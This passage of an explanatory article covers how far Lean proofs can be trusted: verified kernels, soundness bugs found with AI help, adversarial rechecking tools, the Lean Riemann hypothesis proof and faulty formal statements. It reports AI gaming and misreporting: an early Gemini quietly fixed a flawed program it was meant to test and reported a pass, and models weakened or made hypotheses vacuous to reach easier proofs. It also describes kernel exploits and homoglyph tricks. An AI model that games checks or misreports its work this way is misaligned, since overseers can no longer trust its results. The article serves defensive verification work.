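Ordinary tests are unlikely to find such a bug, since nobody writes 17 million nested levels by hand. Lean's developers fixed it after Carneiro's report, and the program now crashes when the overflow occurs. With this fix, Lean4Lean's correctness proof relies on the false assumption that the recorded number always equals the true count. Lean's definition of the recorded number is still visible, and from it one can prove that the number is always below 2^20, whereas the true count can be larger. Carneiro acknowledges that the assumption is unsound. The running program would crash before it reached a counterexample, but Lean's logic does not represent the crash.

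### The flaw in the proof of unique typing

The correctness proof also relies on unique typing, the claim that if a term has types α and β, then α and β are definitionally equal. A related claim, injectivity, is that if `∀ x : A, B` and `∀ x : A′, B′` are definitionally equal, then so are A and A′, and so are B and B′.

Even a simple computation depends on both claims. Suppose the checker replaces `(fun x : A => t) a` with t[a/x], which is valid only if a has type A. Because the original term is well typed, the function has some type `∀ x : A′, B′`, where a has type A′. The function also has a type `∀ x : A, B`. Unique typing implies that the two function types are equal, and injectivity then implies that A equals A′, so a has type A. Without these claims, a computation might turn a well-typed term into an ill-typed one.

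Both claims are hard to prove, though they look obvious, because definitional equality can link two types by a long chain of steps, and it is hard to rule out a chain from one function type to an unrelated one. Typing and definitional equality also depend on each other. Typing uses equality in the conversion rule, and equality uses typing in proof irrelevance, which applies only to proofs of the same proposition.

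To avoid a circular argument, Carneiro's thesis sorted derivations into levels and used induction on the level. Carneiro (2024), an early version of the Lean4Lean paper, reported an error in this argument. If e has a derivation at level i and e′ has one at level j, the proof requires that substituting e′ for a variable in e give a derivation at level max(i, j). In general, the result is only at level i + j, because the substitution can put the derivation for e′ at the deepest point of the derivation for e. Carneiro still believes that unique typing and injectivity are true, but he now lists them as conjectures.

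Carneiro says that the flaw does not affect the soundness theorem. The model in his thesis relies on unique typing because it uses the universe of a term's type to decide whether the term is a proof, but he says the thesis also describes ways to construct the model without unique typing. This is credible because the encoding of functions that Lee and Werner used for Rocq treats proofs and other functions alike, so a model does not have to distinguish them. However, Carneiro has not yet formalized the soundness proof in a proof assistant, and the error in the thesis was discovered only when he began to formalize the theory.

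### A new method for injectivity

The two usual methods for proving injectivity both fail for Lean. One is to show that different ways of computing a term always lead to a common result. Eta for functions, which makes f equal to `fun x => f x`, causes trouble here. Consider this term:

`fun x : A => (fun y : B => y) x`

Substituting x for y gives `fun x : A => x`, while eta gives `fun y : B => y`. These reduce to the same term only if A and B are equal. The other method, normalization, does not work for Lean because Ω never stops computing.

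*Definitional Inversion, Without Normalisation* (Carneiro, Coquand and colleagues, 2026) gives a method that avoids both obstacles. It describes a type by finite observations, such as "this is a function type". Definitionally equal types have the same observations. If one of the observations is "function type", both types compute to function types whose parts are definitionally equal, which is injectivity. A type whose computation never ends may have no observations, but the method still works, even for a theory in which a universe contains itself. The method needs only elementary induction, so Gödel's theorem does not rule out carrying it out inside Lean.

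Carneiro and colleagues checked the method in Agda (another proof assistant), Lean and Rocq, but only for small theories. The Lean version includes dependent functions, pairs and a one-element type with their eta rules, and natural numbers. They hope to use the Lean and Rocq versions in Lean4Lean and MetaRocq, the equivalent project for Rocq, but say that scaling the method up remains a significant challenge. The open details include inductive types in general and the combination of proof irrelevance with the rule that made the cast in Ω disappear. Unique typing for Lean's full theory was therefore still a conjecture as of July 2026.

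### MetaRocq

MetaRocq, formerly MetaCoq, has proved more of its theory than Lean4Lean has, but supports fewer features of the real system. The project responds to Rocq's record of about one critical bug a year, according to *Correct and Complete Type Checking and Certified Erasure for Coq, in Coq* (Sozeau, Forster and colleagues, 2024; published in the Journal of the ACM, January 2025).

*Touring the MetaCoq Project* (Sozeau, 2021) lists the main results. The project formalized Rocq's type theory and proved that different ways of computing a term lead to a common result, and that computation preserves types. It also proved that terms have principal types. These replace unique typing, which fails in Rocq because a member of one universe also counts as a member of higher ones. From these results, the project built a checker and proved it correct and complete, meaning that it accepts all well-typed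 terms of the formalized theory and no others. Lean4Lean cannot be complete, because no terminating program can decide Lean's definitional equality.

MetaRocq's task was easier in one respect, because it defines equality between terms without reference to their types. Typing and equality therefore do not depend on each other. Lean cannot do this because its proof irrelevance rule refers to types.

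The guarantee rests on two assumptions. The first is normalization, as *Martin-Löf à la Coq* (2023) notes. The checker computes with terms until no step remains, and normalization means that this always ends. A proof of normalization for Rocq's full theory would also prove the theory consistent, so Rocq cannot supply one if the theory is consistent. In 1997 Barras and Werner did prove normalization for a checker they verified in Coq, but the theory it checked had no inductive types.

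The second assumption is about the guard condition, Rocq's test that recursive functions terminate. MetaRocq takes the properties this test must have as axioms and does not verify Rocq's code for it. This omission is substantial because Carneiro names guard checkers as a past source of soundness bugs. Lean's kernel has no such test because it receives only recursors.

Several features of Rocq are also missing. *Coq Coq Correct!*, an earlier paper on the project, leaves out the module system and template polymorphism, which lets a single definition of lists work at different universe levels. Carneiro adds that MetaRocq lacks eta conversion and that the verified checker cannot yet process Rocq's standard library. Work on eta conversion is under way. In July 2026 Carneiro and colleagues still described MetaRocq's untyped approach to equality as a major obstacle to checking large libraries, and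 their new method is partly meant to remove that obstacle.

### What a checker verified in its own logic can establish

A proof in Lean that Lean4Lean is correct gives no evidence that Lean's theory is consistent, because an inconsistent theory would prove any checker correct. Evidence for consistency has to come from the set-theoretic model. Carneiro also plans to formalize the proof that the theory is consistent relative to large cardinals. Together with a complete verification of the checker, the formalized proof would show that the checker never accepts a proof of False, provided enough inaccessible cardinals exist.

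For someone who already trusts the theory, the correctness proof addresses whether the program follows the theory's rules. The theorem is that a derivation exists for every term the checker accepts. No finite calculation could refute this, just as none could refute a claim that a program halts, so trusting Lean's consistency alone is not quite enough to justify believing the theorem.

The correctness proof is also circular in practice, because some kernel has to check it, and a bug in that kernel could in principle make it accept a faulty proof. A proof written in good faith is unlikely to trigger a bug like the overflow, which took millions of nested levels, and checking the proof with a separately written checker would reduce the risk further.

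A larger gap is that the theorem concerns Lean4Lean's functions as Lean's logic defines them, while users run compiled code. The two can differ, as they did for the string function behind the short "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem. MetaRocq has made progress here with a verified version of erasure, which removes types and proofs from a program before it runs. Sozeau and colleagues say this makes verified extraction of a safe checker possible in the future.

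So far, attempts at verification have been most useful for finding mistakes. Besides the overflow in Lean, Carneiro mentions a bug in Rocq that the MetaRocq project found while studying whether one can always drop unused variables from a context. A finished proof would also make it safer to change the kernel. Lean's kernel computes inefficiently, but Carneiro considers radical changes to its evaluation method too risky without verification. A faster kernel could do some of the large calculations for which authors now have to trust compiled code.

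## Rechecking a proof from an untrusted source

Until someone verifies a whole kernel, the danger from its remaining bugs depends on who wrote the proof. An author who wants a valid proof is unlikely to trigger a bug like the overflow in universe levels by accident, but one who only wants the kernel to accept the proof will look for such bugs. An AI system may do the same without any bad intention, because a search that keeps whatever the kernel accepts will also keep any exploit it finds.

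The Lean Language Reference calls a proof attempt honest if it is meant to produce a valid proof, even if the tactics behind it contain mistakes. It calls code malicious if it is designed to mislead the user, exploit bugs or compromise the system, and it classes unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious. The tick marks in the editor and the axiom list are usually enough to check an honest proof, but the manual always recommends a tool called comparator for a possibly malicious one.

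### The procedure

The recipient of a proof from an untrusted source should fix the statement separately, build the proof in isolation, export the proof terms, compare the statement and the axioms, and run several up-to-date kernels on the export.

The statement comes first, and the recipient should write it or at least read it line by line. For the small network, the file could look like this:

`import Mathlib`

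`def ReLU (z : ℚ) : ℚ := max 0 z`

`def N (x : ℚ) : ℚ := ReLU (x - 1/2) + ReLU (3/2 - x) - (1 - 1/2^30)`

`theorem N_pos : ∀ x : ℚ, 1/2 ≤ x → x ≤ 3/2 → 0 < N x := sorry`

In Lean users' terms, a challenge is a file that states the theorem and deliberately leaves `sorry` in place of the proof. The author's proof is the solution. A contributor to the Lean community's chat archive recommends challenges that import nothing outside Mathlib, because they give both sides a clear target. Without a challenge, a checking tool has no trusted statement to compare the proof with. LeanParanoia, which looks for known exploits without a reference file, cannot guarantee complete soundness. Its page on Reservoir, Lean's package index, advises users to check critical proofs with a tool that compares a challenge and a solution.

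The next step is to build the solution, which means running the author's code. cr.yp.to's *Verifying leangoppa* (2023), a guide to checking one Lean proof, warns that malicious code anywhere in a project can spoil the verification or destroy files. The build should therefore run in a sandbox, which limits what a program can access on the machine. It can also require powerful hardware. Kevin Buzzard tried to compile Anthropic's 13 million lines of code on Fermat's Last Theorem in a sandbox on his own machine and quickly ran out of memory. Buzzard (2026) writes in *…and the proof is checked in Lean*, a post on his blog Xena, that he refused to make any claims about the code until he could see it compile. Anthropic then lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

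After the build, an export program writes every definition, theorem and proof term to a file as plain data. The kernel can then check this file in a separate process that runs none of the author's code. This stops attacks that tamper with the kernel's memory or skip its checks, but a bug in the kernel could still make it accept an invalid proof term.

Comparator automates most of this. It builds the challenge and the solution in a sandbox, exports both, and checks that the theorem statement and every definition it depends on are the same in each. It also checks that the proof uses only the axioms the recipient allows, and then passes the proof to the kernel. If a solution redefined ReLU to return 1 for every input, the text of `N_pos` would be unchanged and the proof would be trivial, but comparator would find two different definitions of ReLU and reject the solution. With only the three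 standard axioms allowed, it would also reject the short "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that Trail of Bits published. SafeVerify, another tool listed on Reservoir, makes a similar comparison between two compiled Lean files. PutnamBench, a benchmark of competition problems, has used it to verify some of the solutions on its leaderboard.

For the last step, the main alternative to Lean's official kernel is nanoda, which Chris Bailey wrote in Rust. It reads the same export and checks the terms with its own code. The Lean Kernel Arena website tests kernels. According to Lean's slides of June 2026, it hosts the official kernel in C++, nanoda, Lean4Lean, a second Rust kernel called nanobruijn and several others, and anyone can submit a new one. If two kernels disagree on a test, at least one of them has a fault, although sometimes the fault is only that it rejects a valid proof. Before relying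 on a kernel, a recipient can check on the Arena whether it withstands known exploits.

### Bugs found in the kernels

Rocq's developers publish a list of critical bugs in its releases, which Carneiro links to in his paper on Lean4Lean. Anyone who receives a Rocq proof can use the list to see whether the version it was checked with had a known bug. A version with no listed bugs may still have undiscovered ones. Descriptions of known bugs can also be too narrow. The description of the multiplication bug in Rocq's three evaluators, for example, named only the virtual machine.

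In July 2026 Lean's developers fixed a soundness bug in the official kernel that Patrick Hulin had found with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The bug concerned opaque declarations, which are definitions that the kernel never unfolds. The kernel did not check their values for free variables, the placeholders it uses internally for variables in scope. A malicious program could exploit this to get False accepted, but only if it ran in the same process as the kernel, and users of comparator were safe. The notes for the release that fixed the bug, Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), point out that a program in that position already has more direct ways to make the system accept a bad proof.

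On 25 July Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture says that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. Mathematicians have neither proved nor refuted it. The "disproof" contained no `sorry`, and it passed both the official kernel and a week-old version of nanoda. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of False and reported it as bug 14576. Lean's developers proposed a fix within an hour and released it the same day in version 4.32.2.

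The fault was in how the kernel handled nested inductive types (de Moura, 2026, *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*). As with `List Tree`, the kernel temporarily replaces the type that contains the new one with an auxiliary type. If the containing type had a parameter that none of its constructor fields mentioned, this step dropped the parameter, and the kernel never checked the argument supplied for it. Nanoda did check that argument, but the old version had an unrelated bug that kept it from verifying the name of the structure type when a term extracted a field from a structure. The proof was constructed so that the old nanoda wrongly accepted the expression that the official kernel skipped.

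*Lean 4.32.2* (Lean Language Reference, 2026) reports that the bug was exploitable even through comparator. Sandboxing could not help because the faulty declaration was part of the exported data.

Ordinary Lean source does not reach this fault, because the elaborator checks the argument and reports the error. An attacker has to use metaprogramming, which is code that runs during elaboration and can send declarations directly to the kernel. Some Lean users therefore suggested restricting metaprogramming, but de Moura rejects this because an attacker could also write the compiled files directly or alter the computer's memory, and because soundness must not depend on whether an untrusted component builds a bad term. His argument follows from the de Bruijn criterion, since an elaborator that had to filter out bad declarations would become part of the trusted base.

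De Moura also calls 14576 an implementation bug, not a hole in Lean's theory. That is plausible, because the rules require every argument to have the right type and the kernel failed to check one. However, the soundness proof does not yet cover nested types, so this part of the theory has no complete soundness proof.

After these cases, Daniel Selsam of OpenAI examined the kernel with an AI system specialized in cybersecurity and found further mistakes, which led to six fixes. The release notes for Lean 4.33.0 classify two of these as unrelated to any known soundness problem and one as addressing a possible soundness issue. The other three fixed soundness bugs, which appear in this table with the two from July.

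| What the kernel failed to do | Found by | Could it affect comparator users? |
|---|---|---|
| reject free variables in opaque values | Hulin, with GPT-5.6 Sol | no |
| check arguments to unused parameters in nested types | Kumar, with AI assistance | yes |
| recognize that some universe levels can simplify to `Prop` | Selsam, with a cybersecurity AI | yes |
| handle one case in the module system soundly | Selsam, with a cybersecurity AI | no |
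| reject names that clash with its own names for nested types | Selsam, with a cybersecurity AI | no |

Three of these five faults require access that the export step removes. The other two remain after export, so the recipient needs a second kernel to guard against them. One such kernel, nanoda, caught all the mistakes that Selsam found. The web version of comparator now runs nanoda by default, and Lean's developers follow nanoda's changes daily to keep their tools current.

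### How far independent kernels multiply safety

Journalists and Lean's developers often cite the variety of kernels as a reason for trust. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that a bug in one kernel is unlikely to be present in another because programmers have written them in several languages. If each of three kernels wrongly accepted one false proof in a thousand, and their errors were independent, all three would accept only one false proof in a billion.

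This calculation is appropriate for accidents. An attacker chooses the proof, so the risk in an attack depends on whether there is any proof of False that all the kernels accept, not on how common such proofs are among all false proofs.

Separate bugs in two kernels do not necessarily let an invalid proof pass both. Nanoda would reject a proof that exploited only the official kernel's bug, and the official kernel would reject one that exploited only nanoda's. A file containing both proofs would fail in both kernels. The Collatz file passed both because the official kernel skipped an expression, which could therefore be anything, including one that nanoda checked incorrectly. Bugs that make a kernel skip a check are easier to combine with other bugs than those that make it compute a wrong result.

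So each additional kernel forces an attacker to find another bug that is compatible with the others. This makes an attack harder, but how much harder depends on how easily people and AI systems can find bugs. Kumar believes that the timing of the two bugs was a coincidence, though he cannot rule out that his model had seen the report about nanoda. Joachim Breitner suggested that both became known in the same month because models strong enough to find them had become available. If he is right, finding a second bug may not be much harder than finding the first.

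De Moura concludes that checking with an independent kernel still works if users keep both kernels up to date. The Collatz case supports this, since the nanoda bug had been public and fixed for days, and a current copy would have rejected the file. But updating only protects against reported bugs, so an attacker who kept two compatible bugs secret would still defeat two current kernels.

Kernels also differ in how independent they are. Lean4Lean had bug 14576 too, because its code for inductive types is a port of the official kernel's, so its agreement with the official kernel on nested types was no evidence of correctness. Using a different language for the port helps against errors such as memory corruption, but the port still copies the original logic, including its omissions. Carneiro acknowledges that there are reasons not to use Lean for a truly independent verifier. However, de Moura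 expects that completing Lean4Lean's correctness proof for inductive types would have exposed the missing check.

Even kernels with no common code share their input. A fault in exporting the challenge is more serious than one in exporting the solution, because the kernels still check the exported solution, whereas a faulty challenge would make every later step use the wrong statement. The kernels also implement the same theory, so if Lean's rules were inconsistent, they could all correctly accept a proof of False.

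### The Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. Bernhard Riemann proposed the hypothesis in 1859, and it is closely connected with the distribution of the prime numbers. It states that the zeta function, a function on the complex numbers, equals zero only at points with real part 1/2, apart from the "trivial" zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on.

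Alpöge released a Lean library rather than a conventional paper. The library has 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files, according to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026), and he acknowledges that he does not yet understand all of the mathematics in it. At that point, nearly all the evidence for the proof came from machine checking. One day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities issued a joint statement certifying that the theorem was stated correctly and that the proof was correct. The Lean Focused Research Organization, the non-profit that develops Lean, endorsed it.

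Eight days before the announcement, Buzzard published four questions to ask about any theorem that someone claims to have checked in Lean: whether the statement is the right one, whether the code compiles, whether the code proves exactly that statement, and whether it exploits a fault in Lean. He was responding to OpenAI's release of 722 mathematics papers in October, about 45% of which came with Lean code. Xataka, a Spanish technology site, lists the questions and applies them to Alpöge's proof.

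A person has to check that the formal statement matches the intended theorem, and the work involved varies enormously. Of about 290 OpenAI results with Lean code, Buzzard counts around 38 in which the code does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not claimed that it did. At the other extreme, the company Axiom announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, whose statement relies on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the most complicated definitions carefully.

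For the Riemann hypothesis, Mathlib already contained a definition, `RiemannHypothesis`. Apart from small differences in notation, it reads:

`∀ s : ℂ, riemannZeta s = 0 → (¬∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1)) → s ≠ 1 → s.re = 1/2`

The second condition excludes the trivial zeros. The third excludes the point 1, where the zeta function has no value in ordinary mathematics but Lean assigns one by convention. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had described the formal statement more than a year earlier, so neither Alpöge nor Claude could have adapted it to suit the proof. The statement still depends on Mathlib's definition of `riemannZeta`. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT who published a log of his checks, also tested whether the proof yields other statements equivalent to the hypothesis. This test can reveal a wrong definition, because known equivalences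 would probably fail under it.

Sutherland compiled all 175,187 files without an error, and dozens of other people also compiled the library. Xataka reports that an isolated rebuild at MIT was byte-for-byte identical to the original. Alpöge is therefore unlikely to have distributed compiled files that differ from what the source code produces.

*Гипотеза Римана* (2026), a report on the Russian site iXBT, reports that two independent tools compared the proofs with their intended statements and confirmed that the library proves five specified theorems. Xataka names comparator as one of the tools, and Sutherland used the comparison function of con-leche, a separate proof checker. The theorems include a generalized version of the Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, a family of functions related to the zeta function, but do not cover the wider classes of L-functions for which mathematicians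 also expect the hypothesis to hold. The five theorems use only Lean's three standard axioms, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). This agrees with Alpöge's claim, which thezvi reproduces in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, that he and Claude formalized the arguments "without assumptions".

**Faults in Lean.** Here the evidence comes from running several checkers:

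| Checker | Reported result |
|---|---|
| official kernel | accepted every module; recheck of the full export still running on 22 November |
| nanoda | accepted the full export in 27 minutes 42 seconds |
| con-leche | accepted the full export in 3 minutes 15 seconds |
| Lean4Lean | accepted all 175,187 modules, five of them only after Sutherland raised a limit on computation |

The accounts differ on whether the official kernel had finished checking the proof. The joint statement lists it among the checkers that had examined the proof, and Xataka reports that every kernel accepted it. But iXBT, citing Sutherland's log as updated on 22 November, reports that the official kernel's recheck of the full export and an end-to-end check were both unfinished. These accounts are compatible if the first two refer to the module-by-module check. The unfinished recheck would mainly guard against interference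 during the build, and nanoda and con-leche had already examined the exported data outside the build.

According to the joint statement, as reported in Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the checkers con-leche and con-ron have formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect proof. Such a correctness proof would protect against exploits better than another unverified kernel, since it covers bugs that nobody has found. However, by Gödel's theorem, if Lean is consistent, it cannot prove that a checker for its full theory never accepts False, so a proof of this has to assume something stronger or restrict what the checker accepts. As with Lean4Lean, the guarantee also depends on the verified code being compiled correctly.

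Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* claims that the proof could be wrong only if all the verification programs had unnoticed bugs at the same time. It could also be wrong if Mathlib defined the zeta function incorrectly or if Lean's theory were inconsistent. Apart from those possibilities, the claim understates the case for the proof, because this particular proof would have to trigger a bug in every checker that made the checker accept an invalid proof. The checkers include nanoda, which does not share the official kernel's code, and con-leche, which has a correctness proof.

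To trust a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a reader needs to assume nothing about Lean's theory beyond its consistency, as with the claim about the small network. If the hypothesis were false, a sufficiently precise calculation could confirm a zero off the critical line. Lean could then prove that this zero exists, which would contradict the original proof.

Xataka reports that Sutherland told *Scientific American* the probability of something being wrong is "approximately zero". The checks justify nearly that much confidence in the formal theorem. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the checks and found no errors, whereas unwire.hk mentions only his draft explanation of the mathematics.

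The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November. Its rules require publication in a qualifying outlet, a wait of at least two years, and general acceptance among mathematicians.

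## Checking that the formal statement says what was meant

The kernels' acceptance of Alpöge's library establishes only the theorem as the files state it. Mathlib contained that statement before anyone had a proof. A certificate for an AI system usually lacks this advantage, because someone has to write a new formal statement for each system and may have a language model do it.

In *How to Believe a Machine-Checked Proof* (1998), Randy Pollack distinguished the question of whether a file contains a proof of a given formula from the question of whether that formula expresses the intended theorem. A simple checker can answer the first mechanically, but the second is informal and requires someone to read the formula. That reader can ignore the proof, however long it is, and any definitions used only in the proof, but must read the statement and the definitions it depends on.

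### Reading a statement down to its definitions

The theorem about the small network was

`∀ x : ℚ, 1/2 ≤ x → x ≤ 3/2 → 0 < N x`

The first step is to expand the definitions. In Lean, `#print N` displays the definition of N, which mentions ReLU, and `#print ReLU` displays `max 0 z`. Substituting both turns the conclusion into

`0 < max 0 (x - 1/2) + max 0 (3/2 - x) - (1 - 1/2^30)`

The next thing to check is the notation. Arrows group to the right, so A → B → C means A → (B → C), which makes both bounds hypotheses. Powers bind more tightly than division, so `1/2^30` is 1 divided by 2^30. The meaning of `/`, `-` and `≤` depends on the types of their operands. Here x is rational, so the elaborator treats 1 and 2 as rational too, and `1/2` is one half. For natural numbers, `/` rounds down and `-` stops at zero, so 1/2 and 1 − 3 are both 0. Even for rational numbers, Lean's library defines x/0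 as 0, so a claim that a ratio stays below a positive limit is automatically true wherever the denominator is zero.

Implicit conversions are easier to miss. If a natural number appears where Lean requires a rational one, the elaborator converts it and marks the conversion with an arrow, `↑`. The arrow's position matters because in `↑(1/2)`, the division may have happened among the natural numbers before the conversion, making the result 0. The command `set_option pp.all true` makes Lean print every conversion, hidden argument and full name. The output is too long to read comfortably, but it is useful for checking a particular symbol.

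A reader expanding the definitions in a formal statement has to stop somewhere. ℚ and `max` are reasonable places to stop, because other people have proved many theorems about them that would fail if their definitions were wrong. A definition the author wrote last week has not been tested this way, so the reader should expand it fully.

### When the printed statement misleads

Proof assistants store terms and print them as text, which can misrepresent them. Freek Wiedijk examined this problem in *Pollack-inconsistency* (2012). If a system prints a theorem and then parses that text as a different formula, a user may believe the system has proved something it has not. In the worst case, the printed theorem is false even though the kernel has made no mistake. Wiedijk showed that this could happen in many proof assistants of the time and argued that a small change to the printing code would prevent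 it. For example, a printer can parse its own output and switch to a more explicit form whenever the result differs from the original term.

*Lies, Damned Lies, and Proofs: Formal Methods are not Slopless*, a LessWrong post from January 2026, gives a related example in its section *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust*. ACL2, a proof assistant based on the programming language Lisp, lets users open a "trust me" scope in which they take responsibility for soundness. The post uses such a scope to prove 1 + 1 = 3, which looks absurd only if the reader assumes that the plus sign still means addition.

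Even a system that always reads its own output correctly can fool a person. Lean allows Greek letters in names, and the Greek capital nu looks like a Latin N. An author could write this definition with a nu:

`def Ν (x : ℚ) : ℚ := 1`

The theorem `0 < Ν x` is then trivial and looks exactly like the conclusion of `N_pos`, although Lean treats the two letters as different. Comparator would reject the substitution, provided the recipient wrote the challenge file. One commenter on the LessWrong post similarly writes top-level statements with as little AI help as possible, so that any mistakes in them are the commenter's own and hopefully random.

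### Three faulty versions of the network theorem

Honest mistakes are harder to catch because the recipient may make them too. The following statements all resemble the theorem about the network, and Lean accepts a short proof of each.

`∀ x : ℚ, 3/2 ≤ x → x ≤ 1/2 → 0 < N x`

Here the author has swapped the bounds. No number is both at least 3/2 and at most 1/2, so the statement is **vacuous**, meaning that it is true only because nothing satisfies its hypotheses. The same hypotheses would also prove that N(x) is negative. The test is to ask for a witness, an input that satisfies all the hypotheses at once. For the correct theorem, x = 1 works, and Lean confirms this with simple arithmetic:

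`example : ∃ x : ℚ, 1/2 ≤ x ∧ x ≤ 3/2 := ⟨1, by norm_num, by norm_num⟩`

If the bounds are swapped, no witness exists. A single witness does not show that the range is as wide as intended, so it is better to test both endpoints too. In a statement with fifty hypotheses, a contradiction between two of them can be hard to see, and finding a separate witness for each hypothesis would not reveal it.

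The short news item *zksecurity launched a lean4 challenge to formally verify zk circuits* describes what may be a deliberate case. In a competition to verify cryptographic circuits cheaply in Lean, the firm QED Audit apparently took over the leaderboard by making the hypothesis of each required implication false. The item offers this explanation only tentatively.

`∀ x : ℕ, 1/2 ≤ x → x ≤ 3/2 → 0 < N x`

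This version changes only the type of x. Because x is now a natural number, Lean also treats the bounds as natural numbers, so 1/2 becomes 0 and 3/2 becomes 1. The theorem therefore covers only the inputs 0 and 1, and 0 is outside the intended range. N(0) is 1/2 + 2^-30 and N(1) is 2^-30, so the statement is true. Lean's printed form differs only in the type and an arrow in `N ↑x`.

Evaluating small cases exposes the mistake. `#eval (1/2 : ℕ)` prints 0, and the input 0 passes a lower bound that should exclude it. The witness test would not catch this, because x = 1 still satisfies both hypotheses.

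If the author had also defined N on the natural numbers, the mistake would have shown up during the proof attempt. Subtraction would stop at zero and 1/2^30 would round down to 0, so N(0) and N(1) would both be 0 and the claim would be false. The author would fail to prove it, and an automatic prover asked to prove the negation would succeed with x = 0. It is therefore worth trying to prove the negation of any statement before trying to prove the statement itself. But this does not catch the more dangerous mistakes, which leave the statement true.

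`∃ x : ℚ, 1/2 ≤ x ∧ x ≤ 3/2 ∧ 0 < N x`

This statement requires a positive output for at least one input in the range, and x = 1 proves it. An author can detect the fault by trying to derive a consequence of the intended theorem, such as `0 < N (3/4)`. This follows from the correct theorem by substituting 3/4 for x and checking the two bounds, but it does not follow from the existential version, because the positive output might come from a different input. An author should choose such consequences before looking at the formal statement, preferably ones that the device will rely on.

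One further test catches all three faults. The author first separates the property from the network:

`def Safe (f : ℚ → ℚ) : Prop := ∀ x : ℚ, 1/2 ≤ x → x ≤ 3/2 → 0 < f x`

The certificate then becomes a proof of `Safe N`, and we can test the same property on a network that ought to fail. For example, B(x) = 5/4 − x outputs −1/4 at x = 3/2, so Lean can prove `¬ Safe B` by evaluating B at that point. But the three faulty versions all remain true when B replaces N, because the first is still vacuous, the second checks only B(0) = 5/4 and B(1) = 1/4, and x = 1 still proves the third. If nobody can prove that a deliberately bad network violates the specification, the specification is probably too weak.

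Separating out the property also allows a comparison between two specifications written independently. It would be pointless to prove that two theorems about N are equivalent, because any two true statements are. The correct theorem and the vacuous one would pass. The informative comparison is whether the two properties agree for every function f:

`∀ f : ℚ → ℚ, Safe f ↔ Safe' f`

A proof of this shows that the two authors wrote the same property, though both may have misunderstood what the manufacturer wanted.

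### Statements written by language models

Language models make the same mistakes as people, and they sometimes replace the problem with an easier one. In an experiment described in the LessWrong post, an early version of Google's Gemini was asked to write a test for a deliberately flawed sorting program. Gemini wrote the test but also corrected the program, ran the test on the corrected version and reported that it had passed. The post warns that a model may likewise simplify software that it finds too complex to verify and prove the simpler version correct, even though the bugs were in the complexity it removed.

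The post also discusses translations from Python into Lean. Someone might prove that such a translation preserves the behaviour of the original code, but only under the assumption that the code terminates. The theorem would then be of little use for a program that might run forever.

Jones (2026) shared the post on a system safety mailing list in *Bugs in LLM generated proofs*. He called it a particularly insidious bug when a model rewrites a question to make it easier to prove without showing that the new question is equivalent to the old one. He prefers models that display their chain of thought, because he can see how they interpreted his question. The chain of thought can help find a misreading, but the formal statement is better evidence because it is what the kernel checks.

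The risk of an unfaithful translation grows if the model can try again. Suppose it writes twenty formal versions of a claim and returns the first one it can prove. It won't return versions that are false by mistake, or correct versions that are too hard to prove. Vacuous and weakened versions are the easiest to prove, so the returned statement is more likely to be one of these than a version picked at random from the twenty. A successful proof is therefore not good evidence that the translation was faithful. The remedy is to settle on the statement before the search for a proof begins.

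Some replies to the post were more optimistic. One commenter argued that proof assistants are much closer to withstanding manipulation than other systems, and blamed Lean's remaining weaknesses on a lack of effort by its developers rather than any fundamental difficulty. They later pointed to comparator as a tool designed for this purpose. Comparator addresses attacks on the software well, but it cannot detect whether the author of a challenge should have written ℚ instead of ℕ. Another commenter proposed writing software in Lean from the start, which would remove one translation. In reply, one of the authors predicted that most people who program with AI will continue to use Python and TypeScript. Even a program written in Lean needs a specification, and the post lists finding out and validating what users want as a main way forward.

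Miranda (2026), in *Asking the Right Question*, recommends a similar division of labour for overseeing AI agents, in which the verifier checks the answer and a person checks the question. He thinks deciding what to ask may be the part people cannot delegate. For a certificate, this division is practical only if the question is much shorter than the answer, as it was for the Riemann hypothesis but not for the classification of finite simple groups.

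These cases show that mistranslations happen, but not how often. To measure the rate, experts would need to compare each translation in a sample chosen in advance with its prose original, without knowing whether a proof exists. The share of translations that compile does not measure this, since all three faulty versions of the network theorem compile. Buzzard's count of OpenAI's mathematical results does not give the rate either. For roughly 13% of the results, the Lean code does not state the paper's main theorem, but not all of these are translation errors, and the count does not show how many of the other statements are subtly wrong.

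### The dispute over the Navier–Stokes problem

Even careful readers who agree on what a theorem states can disagree about whether it answers the original question. This happened in September 2026, when OpenAI announced a Lean-checked solution to one of the Clay Institute's million-dollar problems. The Navier–Stokes equations describe the velocity u and pressure p of a fluid with viscosity ν under an external force f:

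∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = νΔu − ∇p + f

div u = 0

The first equation is Newton's second law for a small piece of fluid, and the second means that the fluid is incompressible. Mathematicians want to know whether a flow that starts out smooth, with derivatives of every order, can reach infinite speed in finite time. In *Existence and Smoothness of the Navier–Stokes Equation* (2022), the official description of the problem, Charles Fefferman asks for a proof of any one of four statements. Two of them concern fluids that fill all of space:

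- **Option A:** without an external force, every smooth initial flow that dies away at large distances has a smooth solution of bounded energy for all time.
- **Option C:** for some smooth initial flow and some smooth external force, both of which die away at large distances, no such solution exists.

Options B and D are the corresponding statements for flows that repeat periodically in space.

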